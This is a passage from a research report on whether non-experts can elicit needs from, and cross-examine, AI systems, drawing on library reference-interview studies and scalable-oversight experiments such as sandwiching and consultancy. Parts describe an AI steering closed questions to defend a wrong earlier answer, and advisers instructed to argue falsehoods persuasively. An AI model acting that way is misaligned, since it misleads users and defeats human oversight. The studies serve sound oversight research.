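| Visceral need | A real but unexpressed need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction | She feels uneasy whenever she pays the higher rent |
| Conscious need | An ill-defined area of indecision, which she could describe only in a rambling way | Something seems wrong with the increase, and she thinks the law has changed |
| Formalized need | A clear statement of the question | "Do I owe the higher rent?" |
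| Compromised need | The question recast to suit what the system can deliver | "Do you have figures for average rents in Leeds?" |

She asks only for figures because she expects a library to have them, but doesn't expect it to settle a dispute. A librarian who took her request literally would give her correct figures that don't help her.

The librarians Taylor interviewed had seen many such cases. One enquirer asked for an address from a directory and turned out to need a search on moulds. Another wanted to confirm that a certain place existed, which led to a search on rat repellents. Sometimes the librarian never finds out what the person needs. *Voices from the Other Side* (Bidwell, 2007) retells how a Canadian student who wanted to know about jet lag came away with books on how to fly a light aircraft.

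Taylor's librarian works backwards from the compromised need to the formalized one, and if possible to the conscious one, before turning it into a search. People can type whole sentences to a chatbot, so they have less reason to compromise their questions. But a tenant who thinks chatbots are good at looking up figures might still ask only for figures.

### Five things to find out

Taylor interviewed librarians who served specialists such as engineers, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. From these interviews, Taylor identified five kinds of information that a librarian tries to get, roughly in this order.

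The first is the subject. The librarian might ask the tenant whether she wants rents for the whole city or for flats like hers. She says flats like hers, because her rent went up in June.

The second is the tenant's objective, which Taylor considers probably the most critical. People often can't define what they want but can explain why they want it. When the librarian asks what the figures are for, the tenant says she is deciding whether to keep paying the increase. The librarian now has to find out whether the tenant owes the increase at all.

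The third is her background. The librarian needs to know that she rents from a private landlord in England, how much she already understands, and whether she is asking for herself. Taylor's librarians sometimes dealt with a researcher who had been sent by a vice president and didn't know the reason for the question. Someone asking for her sister might likewise not know what the landlord had sent.

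Next, the librarian has to match the enquiry to the way the sources are organised. The official guides cover the tenant's problem under notices and rent review clauses, and their guidance on an increase differs if the landlord used Form 4. A librarian who opens one of these guides during the conversation will see that distinction and ask whether the tenant received Form 4. The tenant then describes the letter, though neither of them had thought about forms when she walked in.

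Finally, the librarian asks the patron what kind of answer she would accept. She may want something to show her landlord, or the name of an adviser she can ring today.

The interviewer's knowledge of the subject also helps draw out the real question. One of Taylor's librarians described an engineer who asked about "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones before the engineer explained that he meant the wrapped type. The librarian had worked in radio engineering and could picture each kind. Someone without that experience might not have known to ask which kind he meant.

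The four levels have weaker support than the five kinds of information. In an introduction to a reprint of Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Tyckoson (2015) writes that Taylor created the levels from the interviews and from students' search diaries. But Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that Taylor had already listed them in earlier work and credited them partly to another author. Taylor's article supports Pikas, because it attributes the five kinds of information to the interviews but not the four levels.

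Even those rest on thin evidence. Pikas notes that the article doesn't explain how Taylor chose the librarians or analysed the recordings, and that it supports its conclusions with only a few quotations. The levels are best treated as a description that many librarians recognise. They would be hard to test, because nobody can observe a need that a person hasn't yet put into words.

### Why people can't say what they lack

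Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, explain why the difficulty goes beyond poor wording. A person with a problem realises they don't know enough to solve it, which Belkin and colleagues call an *anomalous state of knowledge*. The person usually can't specify what would resolve it, because that is the knowledge they are missing.

Search systems of the time looked for the document that best matched the query, which works if the user can describe the document they need. But Belkin and colleagues saw no reason to expect a query to resemble the document that would answer it, since the searcher is writing about something they don't know and the document's author already knows it. The tenant would write about a letter and a rent she can't afford, but the page that would help her is about prescribed forms and transitional rules.

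They proposed asking people to describe their problem instead of the information they wanted. A program would turn each description into a network of words, linking those that occurred close together, and the network's shape would help determine how to search. They tried the interviews and networks with 35 people, and judged from the networks that ordinary matching would suit only two. This judgment doesn't show that the other 33 would have found better documents another way.

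Oddy had already built an experimental system, THOMAS, that used no queries. It showed the user documents, and the user's reactions changed what it showed next. This takes advantage of people often being better at recognising something useful than at asking for it, as Rothe and colleagues' Battleship players were.

The theory covers only people who have noticed a gap in their knowledge. The tenant wonders about her rent, so she has an anomaly in Belkin's sense, but she hasn't noticed that she lacks knowledge about forms. An interview can still help her, because she can describe the letter, the dates and the payments without knowing which of them matters.

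### Open, closed and neutral questions

An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed one limits them to yes or no, or to a set of options. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007) gives examples from librarians' online chats, such as the open question "How are you hoping to use this information?" and the closed question "Do you want the Trenton or Washington representatives?"

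A completely open question such as "Can you tell me more?" may produce a long story that doesn't help. *Neutral questioning* (Dervin and Dewdney, 1986) recommends a technique that gives the conversation more direction. According to *Neutral Questioning* (Lin, 2010), neutral questions are open in form but keep the librarian in control by focusing on three things: the person's situation, the gap in what they know, and how they will use the answer. A librarian could ask the tenant what happened with her rent, what she is unsure about, and what she would do if she knew.

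Asking people how they will use information is hard because "Why do you want this information?" can sound like a demand that they justify themselves. Dewdney and Michell (1997), in *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, argue that the ambiguity of "why" can lead to unproductive or even hostile replies. They suggest explaining the reason for the question or asking a neutral one instead. A chatbot has the same problem if a user takes "Why do you ask?" as suspicion.

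An interviewer can ask neutral questions without knowing in advance what kind of answer to expect. But people mention what seems relevant to them. The tenant might say only that her landlord "gave notice in April." To learn that the notice was an ordinary letter, somebody has to ask a closed question about the form, which requires knowing the rules or having a guide to them.

Librarians also restate the question in their own words. In one of Radford and Connaway's chats, a librarian asked whether the user meant the John Stevens who was chief engineer of the Panama Canal. The user replied that they meant John Stevens III, the father of American railroads. The user didn't need to learn any more railway history to correct the librarian, because people know best what they meant to ask.

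### How well librarians do it

Researchers have tested reference desks by sending people who pose as ordinary users. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) reviews the most famous of these tests, which Hernon and McClure published in 1986. Graduate students visited 26 American public and academic libraries and asked questions from a set of 15, all of which the libraries could answer from government publications they held. Staff answered 241 of 390 questions correctly, or 62 percent. Hernon and McClure combined this with earlier studies, whose results ranged from 50 to 62 percent, and proposed a "55 percent rule".

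When staff failed, they gave wrong information 64 percent of the time and said they didn't know only 20 percent of the time. By these figures, about a quarter of all questions got a wrong answer that the user might have believed. Staff referred the user elsewhere in 17 percent of encounters. Library users have therefore faced a version of the deference problem since well before AI.

The rule itself is doubtful. Bidwell's review reports Hubbertz's argument that researchers made a success rate near 55 percent almost inevitable by using test questions already known to be challenging. It also describes a 2002 study by Saxton and Richardson of more than 3,500 genuine enquiries in California, over 90 percent of which ended in an answer that was at least partly accurate or in an accurate referral. But that standard is more generous, and the librarians knew about the study and reported on their own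 work. They also failed to fill in forms for 15 percent of encounters, possibly the less successful ones. In an earlier study by Weech and Goldhor, successful answers rose by 15 percent when staff knew they were being tested.

We can learn little about interviewing from these figures, because the disguised students came with fixed, factual questions that left little hidden need to uncover. *The Library Visit Study* (Nilsen, 2004), which reports on a long-running Canadian project, is more relevant. Library students asked about something they really wanted to know and wrote down what happened. Staff held an interview in 129 of 261 visits to a desk, or 49 percent. Even one clarifying question at any point counted as an interview, as did repeating the user's key words and pausing for more.

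Online, staff interviewed only 8 of the 40 students who got a reply. All eight had used chat services at university libraries. Librarians thus interviewed about half of the 15 students who used chat, much as they did at the desk, but nobody who wrote by email. Taylor's librarians had complained that a written question doesn't help because it gives them no feedback. One student thought that typing while running a busy desk discouraged a longer conversation, a constraint that doesn't apply to a chatbot.

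When students in the earlier phases were unhappy with the service, a skipped interview was a common problem. But the project measured success by whether students would go back to the same librarian, and 65 percent of desk visitors would. People can be pleased with a wrong answer, so this measure can't show that interviews make answers more accurate.

Better evidence that a librarian's conduct affects accuracy comes from Maryland. A 1983 survey by Gers and Seward found that success depended overwhelmingly on how individual librarians behaved and very little on the library's resources, according to *Brief Intervention to Change Students’ Attitudes Regarding Library Research*. Trainers then taught some librarians a set of model behaviours. In an account published by the Federal Depository Library Program, they report that these librarians later answered more than 77 percent of questions correctly,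 compared with 60 percent for untrained librarians, and attribute the difference to the training. The training covered a range of behaviours, so interviewing can't account for the whole difference, and the trainers were assessing their own programme. Still, a gain of 17 points with no change in the collection suggests that librarians had been failing to answer many questions that their libraries' resources could answer.

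### Building a specification from small choices

An AI can now conduct the interview itself. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, designed a method for people who want a website but can't write a professional specification for one. They present it as a form of scalable oversight, since a user who can't say what they want can't supervise a model that builds it. It works as follows:

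1. The user gives a one-line request, such as wanting to build a platform for sharing recipes.
2. The AI divides the project into a tree. Its five main branches cover the overview, core functions, general requirements such as performance, business rules and the user's experience, and each branch splits into specific decisions.
3. At each decision, the AI asks closed questions, mostly requests to choose or rank options. The user can also say that they don't care or don't know.
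4. The AI summarises the answers as a preference and adds it to a running record.
5. It revises the rest of the tree to fit the record, so earlier choices affect later questions.
6. When no decisions remain, a model writes the full requirements document from the record.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases based on real websites. For each site, an AI wrote a document listing requirements that represented what the user wanted. The score was the share of those requirements that appeared in the document the method produced, as judged by another AI. They compared the method with a coding tool that asked no questions and with an AI that interviewed the user in free conversation.

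| Model | No interview | Free conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The headline gain of 54 percent is for Gemini, compared with free conversation, which had made its document worse than no interview at all. Compared with no interview, the gain is 19 percent for Gemini, 39 percent for GPT-5, and only about 3.5 percent, or two points, for Claude. Two of the three models did worse after free conversation than after no interview, so asking more questions doesn't help by default.

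The websites a model built from the two kinds of document also differed. According to an AI judge, sites built without an interview met 34 percent of the requirements, and those built with the tree met 66 percent.

Keeping track of earlier answers and using them to choose later questions seems to matter more than making each question easy. In separate tests, using closed questions without the tree improved the core functions part by 4.7 percent, while adding the tree, even with a small model managing it, produced a gain of 11.7 percent on the same part.

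"Expert-level" overstates these results. Even with GPT-5, a third of the requirements were missing, and no human expert wrote a document for comparison. Nearly all the users were also simulated by another AI, which could draw its answers from the target document. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients got much more out of chatbots than people did, so real users might gain less here too. One real non-expert worked through 10 cases, and the documents improved as the interview went on, but this person was also given the requirements. The experiment therefore tests how well an interview can transfer a need that is already written down, while Belkin's users couldn't have written down what they needed.

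### Teaching models what to ask

Zhou and colleagues also used simulated users to train a smaller model to conduct the interview. One version learned only from the user's reactions, losing reward whenever the user said "don't care". Its average score rose from 52.7 to 53.6 percent. A second version, also rewarded when its questions brought the document closer to the target, reached 55.9 percent. The first method is interesting because it needs no expert, but it raised the score by less than one point.

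Penalising "don't care" also risks teaching a model to drop important questions. The tenant might say she doesn't care what form the notice was on, because it sounds like paperwork, even though the answer decides her case. "Don't know" didn't count against the model, so it could still ask about things the user didn't understand, provided the user could see why they might matter.

Other researchers have trained models to find out who they are talking to, the third item on Taylor's list. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) first had GPT-4o judge a user's expertise from a single question. When they repeated this five times for each question, the judgements often differed. A novice can paste a question full of jargon from a web page, so the wording alone isn't a reliable guide.

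Their system asks the user directly. It learned to do this by practising on simulated users, each given a map of the knowledge needed for a question, with some parts blanked out. Novices had more blanks than experts, and some users refused to answer clumsy or demanding questions. After each round, a model reviewed the conversations and recorded which kinds of question had revealed the most. The finished system asked an average of 1.2 questions and estimated expertise almost three times as accurately as before. This should make it easier for a chatbot to explain things at the right level, which could have helped the laypeople who struggled with accurate medical answers, but it doesn't make the explanations more likely to be true.

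Whether an interview is worth doing depends on what the user could have supplied without being asked. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) compared three ways of prompting ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on summarising, planning, explaining and coding tasks. Short, vague prompts scored 5.67 out of 8. Letting the model ask one to three questions first raised the score to 6.67. Rewriting the prompt instead, using a checklist of the model's role or rules, the context and the answer's format, raised it to 7.50. For Grok, the questions made almost no difference because its final answers sometimes strayed from the task.

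The study was small, and the people who scored each system also operated it. They knew what they wanted, which makes a checklist easy to fill in. A tenant using the same checklist would explain that she rents privately and wants a short answer, but would still leave out the form. Interviews are meant for people who don't know which details to include, and Ghosh accepts that questions may help them.

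### Medical histories

Doctors take a history for the same reason that librarians interview patrons. Google's AMIE is a conversational system built to take histories. In its developers' 2025 trial, published in *Nature*, actors playing patients consulted either AMIE or a primary care doctor by text. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated its consultations higher on most measures. Few doctors usually consult by text, so the comparison favoured AMIE somewhat. The actors also worked from prepared cases, as the participants in Bean and colleagues' trial did.

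The trial does show that a model can gather the information it needs if it leads the conversation. General chatbots do this less reliably. In Hua and colleagues' tests, they often gave advice before the patient had answered their questions.

A medical history helps the system reach a diagnosis, but the patient still has to decide whether to believe that diagnosis. The doctors in the Boston clinic study could judge what the interview had produced, but a person using a chatbot at home has only the chatbot's conclusion and an impression that it was thorough.

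### Stating a need and checking an answer

A user can tell whether an interview has captured what they meant. The tenant can read a summary of her situation and correct it, as the chat user corrected the librarian about John Stevens, but she can't correct the legal conclusion in the same way. Librarians often finish by asking "Does this completely answer your question?" She would say yes to either of the chatbot's two replies about her rent, because both address what she meant to ask about.

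Taylor's librarians saw the same gap among trained professionals. One described giving chemists and engineers papers that reported different values for the same property, hoping they would work out which to trust. The librarian guessed that about 1 percent did so. Others took the first value in the pile, averaged them, or chose the one that suited their results. This is one person's impression, but the interview had evidently worked, since the chemists and engineers had the right papers.

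Zhou and colleagues distinguish between users who can't specify what they want and users who can't validate what they get, and their method mainly addresses the first problem. A detailed specification helps a little with the second. Someone who has chosen how recipe ratings should work can open the finished site and see whether they work that way, but can't see whether the site stores passwords safely. If the AI never offered a choice about passwords, the specification won't mention them, so checking the site against it won't reveal that they are stored unsafely.

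### When the interviewer has an answer to defend

Every interview leaves some things out, and the interviewer decides which. One of Taylor's librarians compared the process to chess, and Taylor adds that only the librarian knows the rules. Another said that librarians "redefine the problem to match the search strategy". This can distort an enquiry, but a librarian has no stake in the answer, such as whether the tenant owes her rent.

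Suppose instead that the chatbot has already told her that the increase stands because notice came before 1 May. To be safe, she asks it to check by interviewing her. It asks when the letter arrived, when she first paid the higher rent, whether her landlord is private and whether her agreement has a review clause. She answers everything correctly, and it confirms its answer. This can happen even if the chatbot is honest. It has confused two rules, and under the one it is applying, the date decides whether the increase stands, so it has no reason to ask about the form.

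Four sensible questions from the chatbot shouldn't make her much surer of its answer, though they probably will. A chatbot might ask the same four whether its answer was right or wrong, so the interview is barely evidence either way. It would have helped her only if it had brought out a fact that contradicted the answer.

An AI could protect its answer more reliably by asking whether the notice came by letter or by email. The tenant would pick "letter" without noticing that the question had left out Form 4. Zhou and colleagues use closed questions because they make an interview easy for a non-expert, but these questions also give the interviewer the most control over what comes up. They warn that their method could amplify an early misunderstanding until the system settles firmly on the wrong goal, and they don't intend it for safety-critical work. Their concern was mistakes about what the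 user wants, but the same process could entrench a mistake about the facts, especially if the AI had been rewarded for getting its first answer accepted.

Open questions offer some protection, because the tenant may mention the letter while telling her story. She can also have one chatbot draw out the facts before anyone has given a verdict, then take the written summary to another for an answer. That way, the interviewer has no earlier answer to defend. Two copies of the same model may still make the same mistakes about the law, so a second AI assigned to raise objections would be a stronger safeguard. Overseers can separate interviewing from answering more easily than the tenant can, because they decide which system asks the questions and whether it sees the answer first.

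## Cross-examining an answer without expert knowledge

When the chatbot interviews the tenant, it determines what they discuss. She can also question the chatbot about its answer, as a lawyer cross-examines an expert witness. A lawyer can hire another expert to suggest questions, but the tenant has only the chatbot. Since 2022, researchers have tested how well people in her position do.

### The first sandwiching experiment

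Bowman and colleagues gave people hard multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was often wrong. The chatbot ran on an Anthropic language model that is weak by today's standards. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and others from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Participants had five minutes for each story question, which was enough time to search the story for a phrase but not to read it.

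| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who questioned the model scored higher than they did unaided and higher than the model's best scores, which they credited to several tactics. On exam questions, they asked for facts and definitions before asking for the answer, which one participant said "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions, because the model tended not to contradict itself within one chat. On questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation that supported the answer and then looked for it in the text.

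The quotation tactic is verification in the full sense because the evidence is in the story, whereas the exam tactics rely entirely on evidence from the model that the person is trying to check.

One conversation shows how the exam tactics can fail. A participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. They asked the model for background, then whether laissez-faire leadership produced the most, and then whether authoritarian leadership did, starting afresh each time. The model rejected both, so the participant chose democratic leadership. Bowman and colleagues present this as an example of someone accepting plausible but false claims. The model's replies contradicted each other about the least productive style, with one naming laissez-faire leadership and another authoritarian leadership. But the model consistently favoured a style that involved the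 group, so the contradiction didn't reveal the mistake that mattered.

The experiment was small, with five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best performer from each group because both had beaten the model without help. The design requires people who know less than the model, but this choice also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants learned the correct answer after each question, which overseers of a stronger AI usually couldn't do. They also became overconfident. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 exam questions, but it was right on only 81 percent of them.

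### Answering what they knew

The tactics may not explain the gain on exam questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, obtained the transcripts and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. People who cleared the conversation, as cross-examination requires, were also less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication that Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

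They suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A rough calculation supports this. Each question had four options, so if people either knew the answer or guessed blindly, an unaided score of 57.2 percent means they knew about 43 percent of the answers. If they gave those answers themselves and accepted the model's answers to the remaining questions, and the model was right 57.2 percent of the time on those too, they would score about 76 percent, almost exactly their actual score.

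Some questions are hard for everyone, so the model was probably less accurate on the ones people didn't know, and questioning may have helped somewhat. For the stories, the same calculation gives 72 percent, about five points less than people scored. That fits with their being able to check quotations. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and outcome for the stories.

The transcripts also don't show that long conversations cause wrong answers, because people probably ask more when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often. Still, if the gain came mainly from people's own knowledge, it will shrink as models learn what people know. The tenant, who knows no housing law, would have gained little from this strategy even in 2022.

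### Teaching people to cross-examine

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. They gave each of 192 people four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the AI conference AAAI, confirms that participants talked to an early version of GPT-3.5, although one passage of the 2025 paper suggests that the model was GPT-4.

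A tutorial taught participants the tactics from the earlier study. It suggested asking for specific facts, asking about each option separately, and starting a fresh conversation to ask again about claims from a long explanation. It also warned them that the assistant was usually but not always right. Participants could not use Google or any other source, and typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

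Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards, but they would have scored 75 percent if they had accepted the model's direct answer every time. That four-point difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the four points participants lost. The model's direct answer was wrong for 192 of the 768 questions they faced, and they answered 72 of those (38 percent) correctly. Their overall score was 71 percent, so they must have answered about 82 percent of the other 576 correctly. They therefore avoided 72 of the model's errors but gave wrong answers to about 100 questions that the model had answered correctly.

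### Where questioning worked

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of them, participants drew out contradictions that made them doubt the model, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or both.

In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation and stuck to it. It may have responded to a different wording, or its answer may have varied between attempts. A participant who trusted the model would also have been right. In the remaining 12, four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six had learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer and one broke the rules by consulting another source.

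So questioning clearly helped with 40 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or about one in five, which is impressive for people with no legal or medical training. But Recchia and colleagues read only the successful cases. To find out whether a contradiction is good evidence of a mistake, they would also need to know how often the model contradicted itself when its first answer was right. The same tactic may explain some of the 100 or so right answers that participants lost.

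The researchers also tested whether a model could learn from the participants. They showed GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and gave it 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75 percent. Participants were offered special recognition, and in some cases a bonus, if their conversations raised this score by ten points. Nobody succeeded, though one person's conversations raised it to 84.9 percent. Those conversations were unusually long, which Recchia and colleagues think helped mainly by giving the model more room to reconsider. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, so users can get that benefit without asking for it.

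### When a wrong answer is consistent

Looking for contradictions suits a non-expert because it takes little knowledge to see that two statements can't both be true. But it helps tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong.

A model with a patchy grasp of a subject may well contradict itself, because it fills the gaps differently each time, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. If the tenant's chatbot treats any letter as proper notice, she can start ten new chats and ask about the date, the clause and the landlord, and the replies will be consistent. Recchia and colleagues warn that a competent deceiver would also leave no obvious contradictions.

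Suppose an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and cross-examination exposes a contradiction in 10 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an answer that survives has an 87 percent chance of being right. Now suppose a more consistent AI, equally accurate, contradicts itself in 5 percent of its right answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones. An answer that survives then has only a 77 percent chance of being right, barely above the original 75 percent. A user who learned to trust surviving answers from the first AI would trust those from the second too much.

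Contradictions between an answer and something outside the chat, such as the tenant's letter, don't have this weakness, provided something prompts her to look.

### Arguments for both answers

Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants read two short arguments before they began questioning. The model had written one for each option, which amounts to a one-round version of debate.

Participants who read arguments for both sides scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't. The two groups' overall improvement didn't differ significantly, but only the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone. The arguments helped most when the model's direct answer was wrong. In those cases, people who had read both sides were more often right, and the 2025 paper reports no matching loss when the direct answer was correct. The researchers had not planned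 this comparison, so it needs repeating.

However, the participants who read both sides gave less accurate probabilities. Their average Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities fall from what turns out to be true, was 0.376, against 0.329 for the other group (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that the other group trusted a model that was usually right, so their confident judgments were usually correct. With a less reliable model, the result might reverse.

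An argument that the tenant doesn't owe the increase could make her hesitate, and it might also have to refer to Form 4.

### Checking online

The people in that experiment had no outside evidence, but Recchia and colleagues let participants look for it in a second study. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who worked through 48 questions in the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time.

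Half of the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. For a translation into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

The suggested questions didn't help. People who had them scored 73 percent, and people without them scored 74 percent. Among the first 67 participants, those with the questions did slightly worse. The gap disappeared among the other 39, whom the researchers paid extra for each correct answer, but the study could easily have missed a difference in a group that small.

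This study is close to the test proposed near the start, in which non-experts receive an expert's questions and nothing else changes, but here the questions came from the model that had given the answer. Specialists reviewed the questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. They judged only 39 percent of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55 percent of those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. The study therefore doesn't show whether an expert's questions would have helped.

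Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable, because an answer is more likely to be right if a search could have exposed a mistake and didn't. A few wrong answers will still get through by luck. Participants also gained less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. But many of their searches had little chance of exposing the mistake. A tenant who reads about rent review clauses for 20 minutes and finds nothing against the chatbot's answer has learned little if none of the pages discuss how a landlord must give notice.

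Ten other people answered the same questions using the web but no AI, and they also averaged 73 percent. So people with the web, GPT-4 alone, and people with both all scored about the same. If those with both had weighed their own research as separate evidence, they should have done better. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and their scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, but the best two beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

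One possible remedy is to do some research before seeing the AI's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which people and AI systems did worse together when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem.

### Why these tests need a deference baseline

Recchia and colleagues' participants would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer, and this score is their deference baseline. Without such a baseline, any experiment with a good enough AI will seem to show that questioning works, because people who mostly believe a knowledgeable system will score higher than people without help.

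A person's score depends on three things: how often the AI is right (p), the share of its right answers that the person keeps (k), and the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects (c):

score = p × k + (1 − p) × c

The person beats the baseline only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they lose, which means that (1 − p) × c must be larger than p × (1 − k). In Recchia and colleagues' first study, k was about 82 percent and c about 38 percent. Here is how someone with those rates would do with AIs of different accuracy:

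| The AI is right | Accepting every answer | Questioning the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 57% of the time | 57% | 63% |
| 75% of the time | 75% | 71% |
| 95% of the time | 95% | 80% |

With the same skill at questioning, a person can end up with more right answers than a weak AI gives but fewer than a strong one gives. In practice, people would probably defer more to a better AI, so the result for the strong AI is too pessimistic. But to beat an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, a person's rate of correcting wrong answers must be more than 19 times their rate of rejecting right ones, because the AI gives 19 right answers for every wrong one.

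People working with an AI often fail to beat the baseline. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI systems together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better one, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

A person can match the baseline without overseeing the AI well. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 95 percent of the time scores 95 percent without catching any errors. An experiment on oversight therefore also has to report people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

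Experimental results also depend on how researchers choose the AI's answers. In *consultancy* experiments, an AI argues for an assigned answer that is right only half the time, so a person who accepts every answer scores 50 percent. People can easily beat that score and still do worse than they would by trusting an AI that gives its own best answer.

### Separate scores with newer models

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* how much an overall score can hide. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, many resembling real oversight work, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying. They combined three people's answers on each item and compared them with those of recent Claude Sonnet and Gemini models.

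Without help, people were right on 62.5 percent of items and Sonnet on 65.3 percent, but they made different mistakes. On 12.7 percent of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Anyone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 percent.

The researchers then tried two kinds of AI help. In one, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 percent with the candidates and 64.5 percent with the smaller questions. But accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent with the candidates on items Sonnet had got wrong, and from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with the smaller questions on items Gemini had got wrong. Gains on items the models had got right offset most or all of these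 losses.

People often failed to recognise the right answer even when it was one of the three candidates. In the set about lying, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. Rothe and colleagues' Battleship players were much better at choosing from a list.

Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, so other differences between the conditions may have caused part of the drop. Participants also couldn't question the models freely, so the study tests AI help in general rather than cross-examination.

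### An adviser that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026), students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and let it say anything to win. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

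In the last of the five conversations, the adviser always argued against the student's answer to a question the student was unsure about. It won 76 percent of these conversations when arguing for the truth and 82 percent when arguing for a falsehood, a difference small enough to be chance. Students were right on 51 percent of these questions before the conversation and 47 percent after it, so talking to the adviser did not help them tell truth from falsehood. Across the four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answers.

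A record of mistakes did make people more cautious, provided they could see it. When students learned the correct answer after every conversation, they followed an adviser that was always right 67 percent of the time and one that was always wrong 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the adviser that was always right and 48 percent for the one that was always wrong. The tenant is in the second situation, because she may not learn whether the chatbot was right until a tribunal rules on her rent, if it ever does.

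The conversations were brief, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, and nobody had taught the students to cross-examine. Few chatbots have instructions to argue for falsehoods, so the results apply more to a deceptive AI than to an honest one. Students in the first experiment noticed that the adviser was often wrong, but thought honest error was about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead.

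Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right can also decline to judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people this option on hard questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. People with access to AI almost never said they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising errors made them more cautious, but still far less cautious than people without AI.

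Since the advice was always wrong, this study measures only the harm of believing it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that on questions a chatbot answered correctly, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate. Either result alone would be a bad guide for the tenant, because she doesn't know whether her answer is correct.

### How often people question replies

Outside experiments, people are rarely asked to cross-examine an AI. The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to look for 11 habits of skilled AI use in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. Three of the habits involve scrutiny: questioning the model's reasoning, checking facts, and noticing missing context.

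In 86 percent of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context. The comparison doesn't show that continuing a conversation makes people more critical, since sceptical users have a reason to continue. The index also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it doesn't cover people who read one reply and leave.

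Users scrutinised polished work less. In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more instructions at the start, and were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and to specify a format (by 14.5). But they were less likely to question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points), check facts (by 3.7) or notice missing context (by 5.2).

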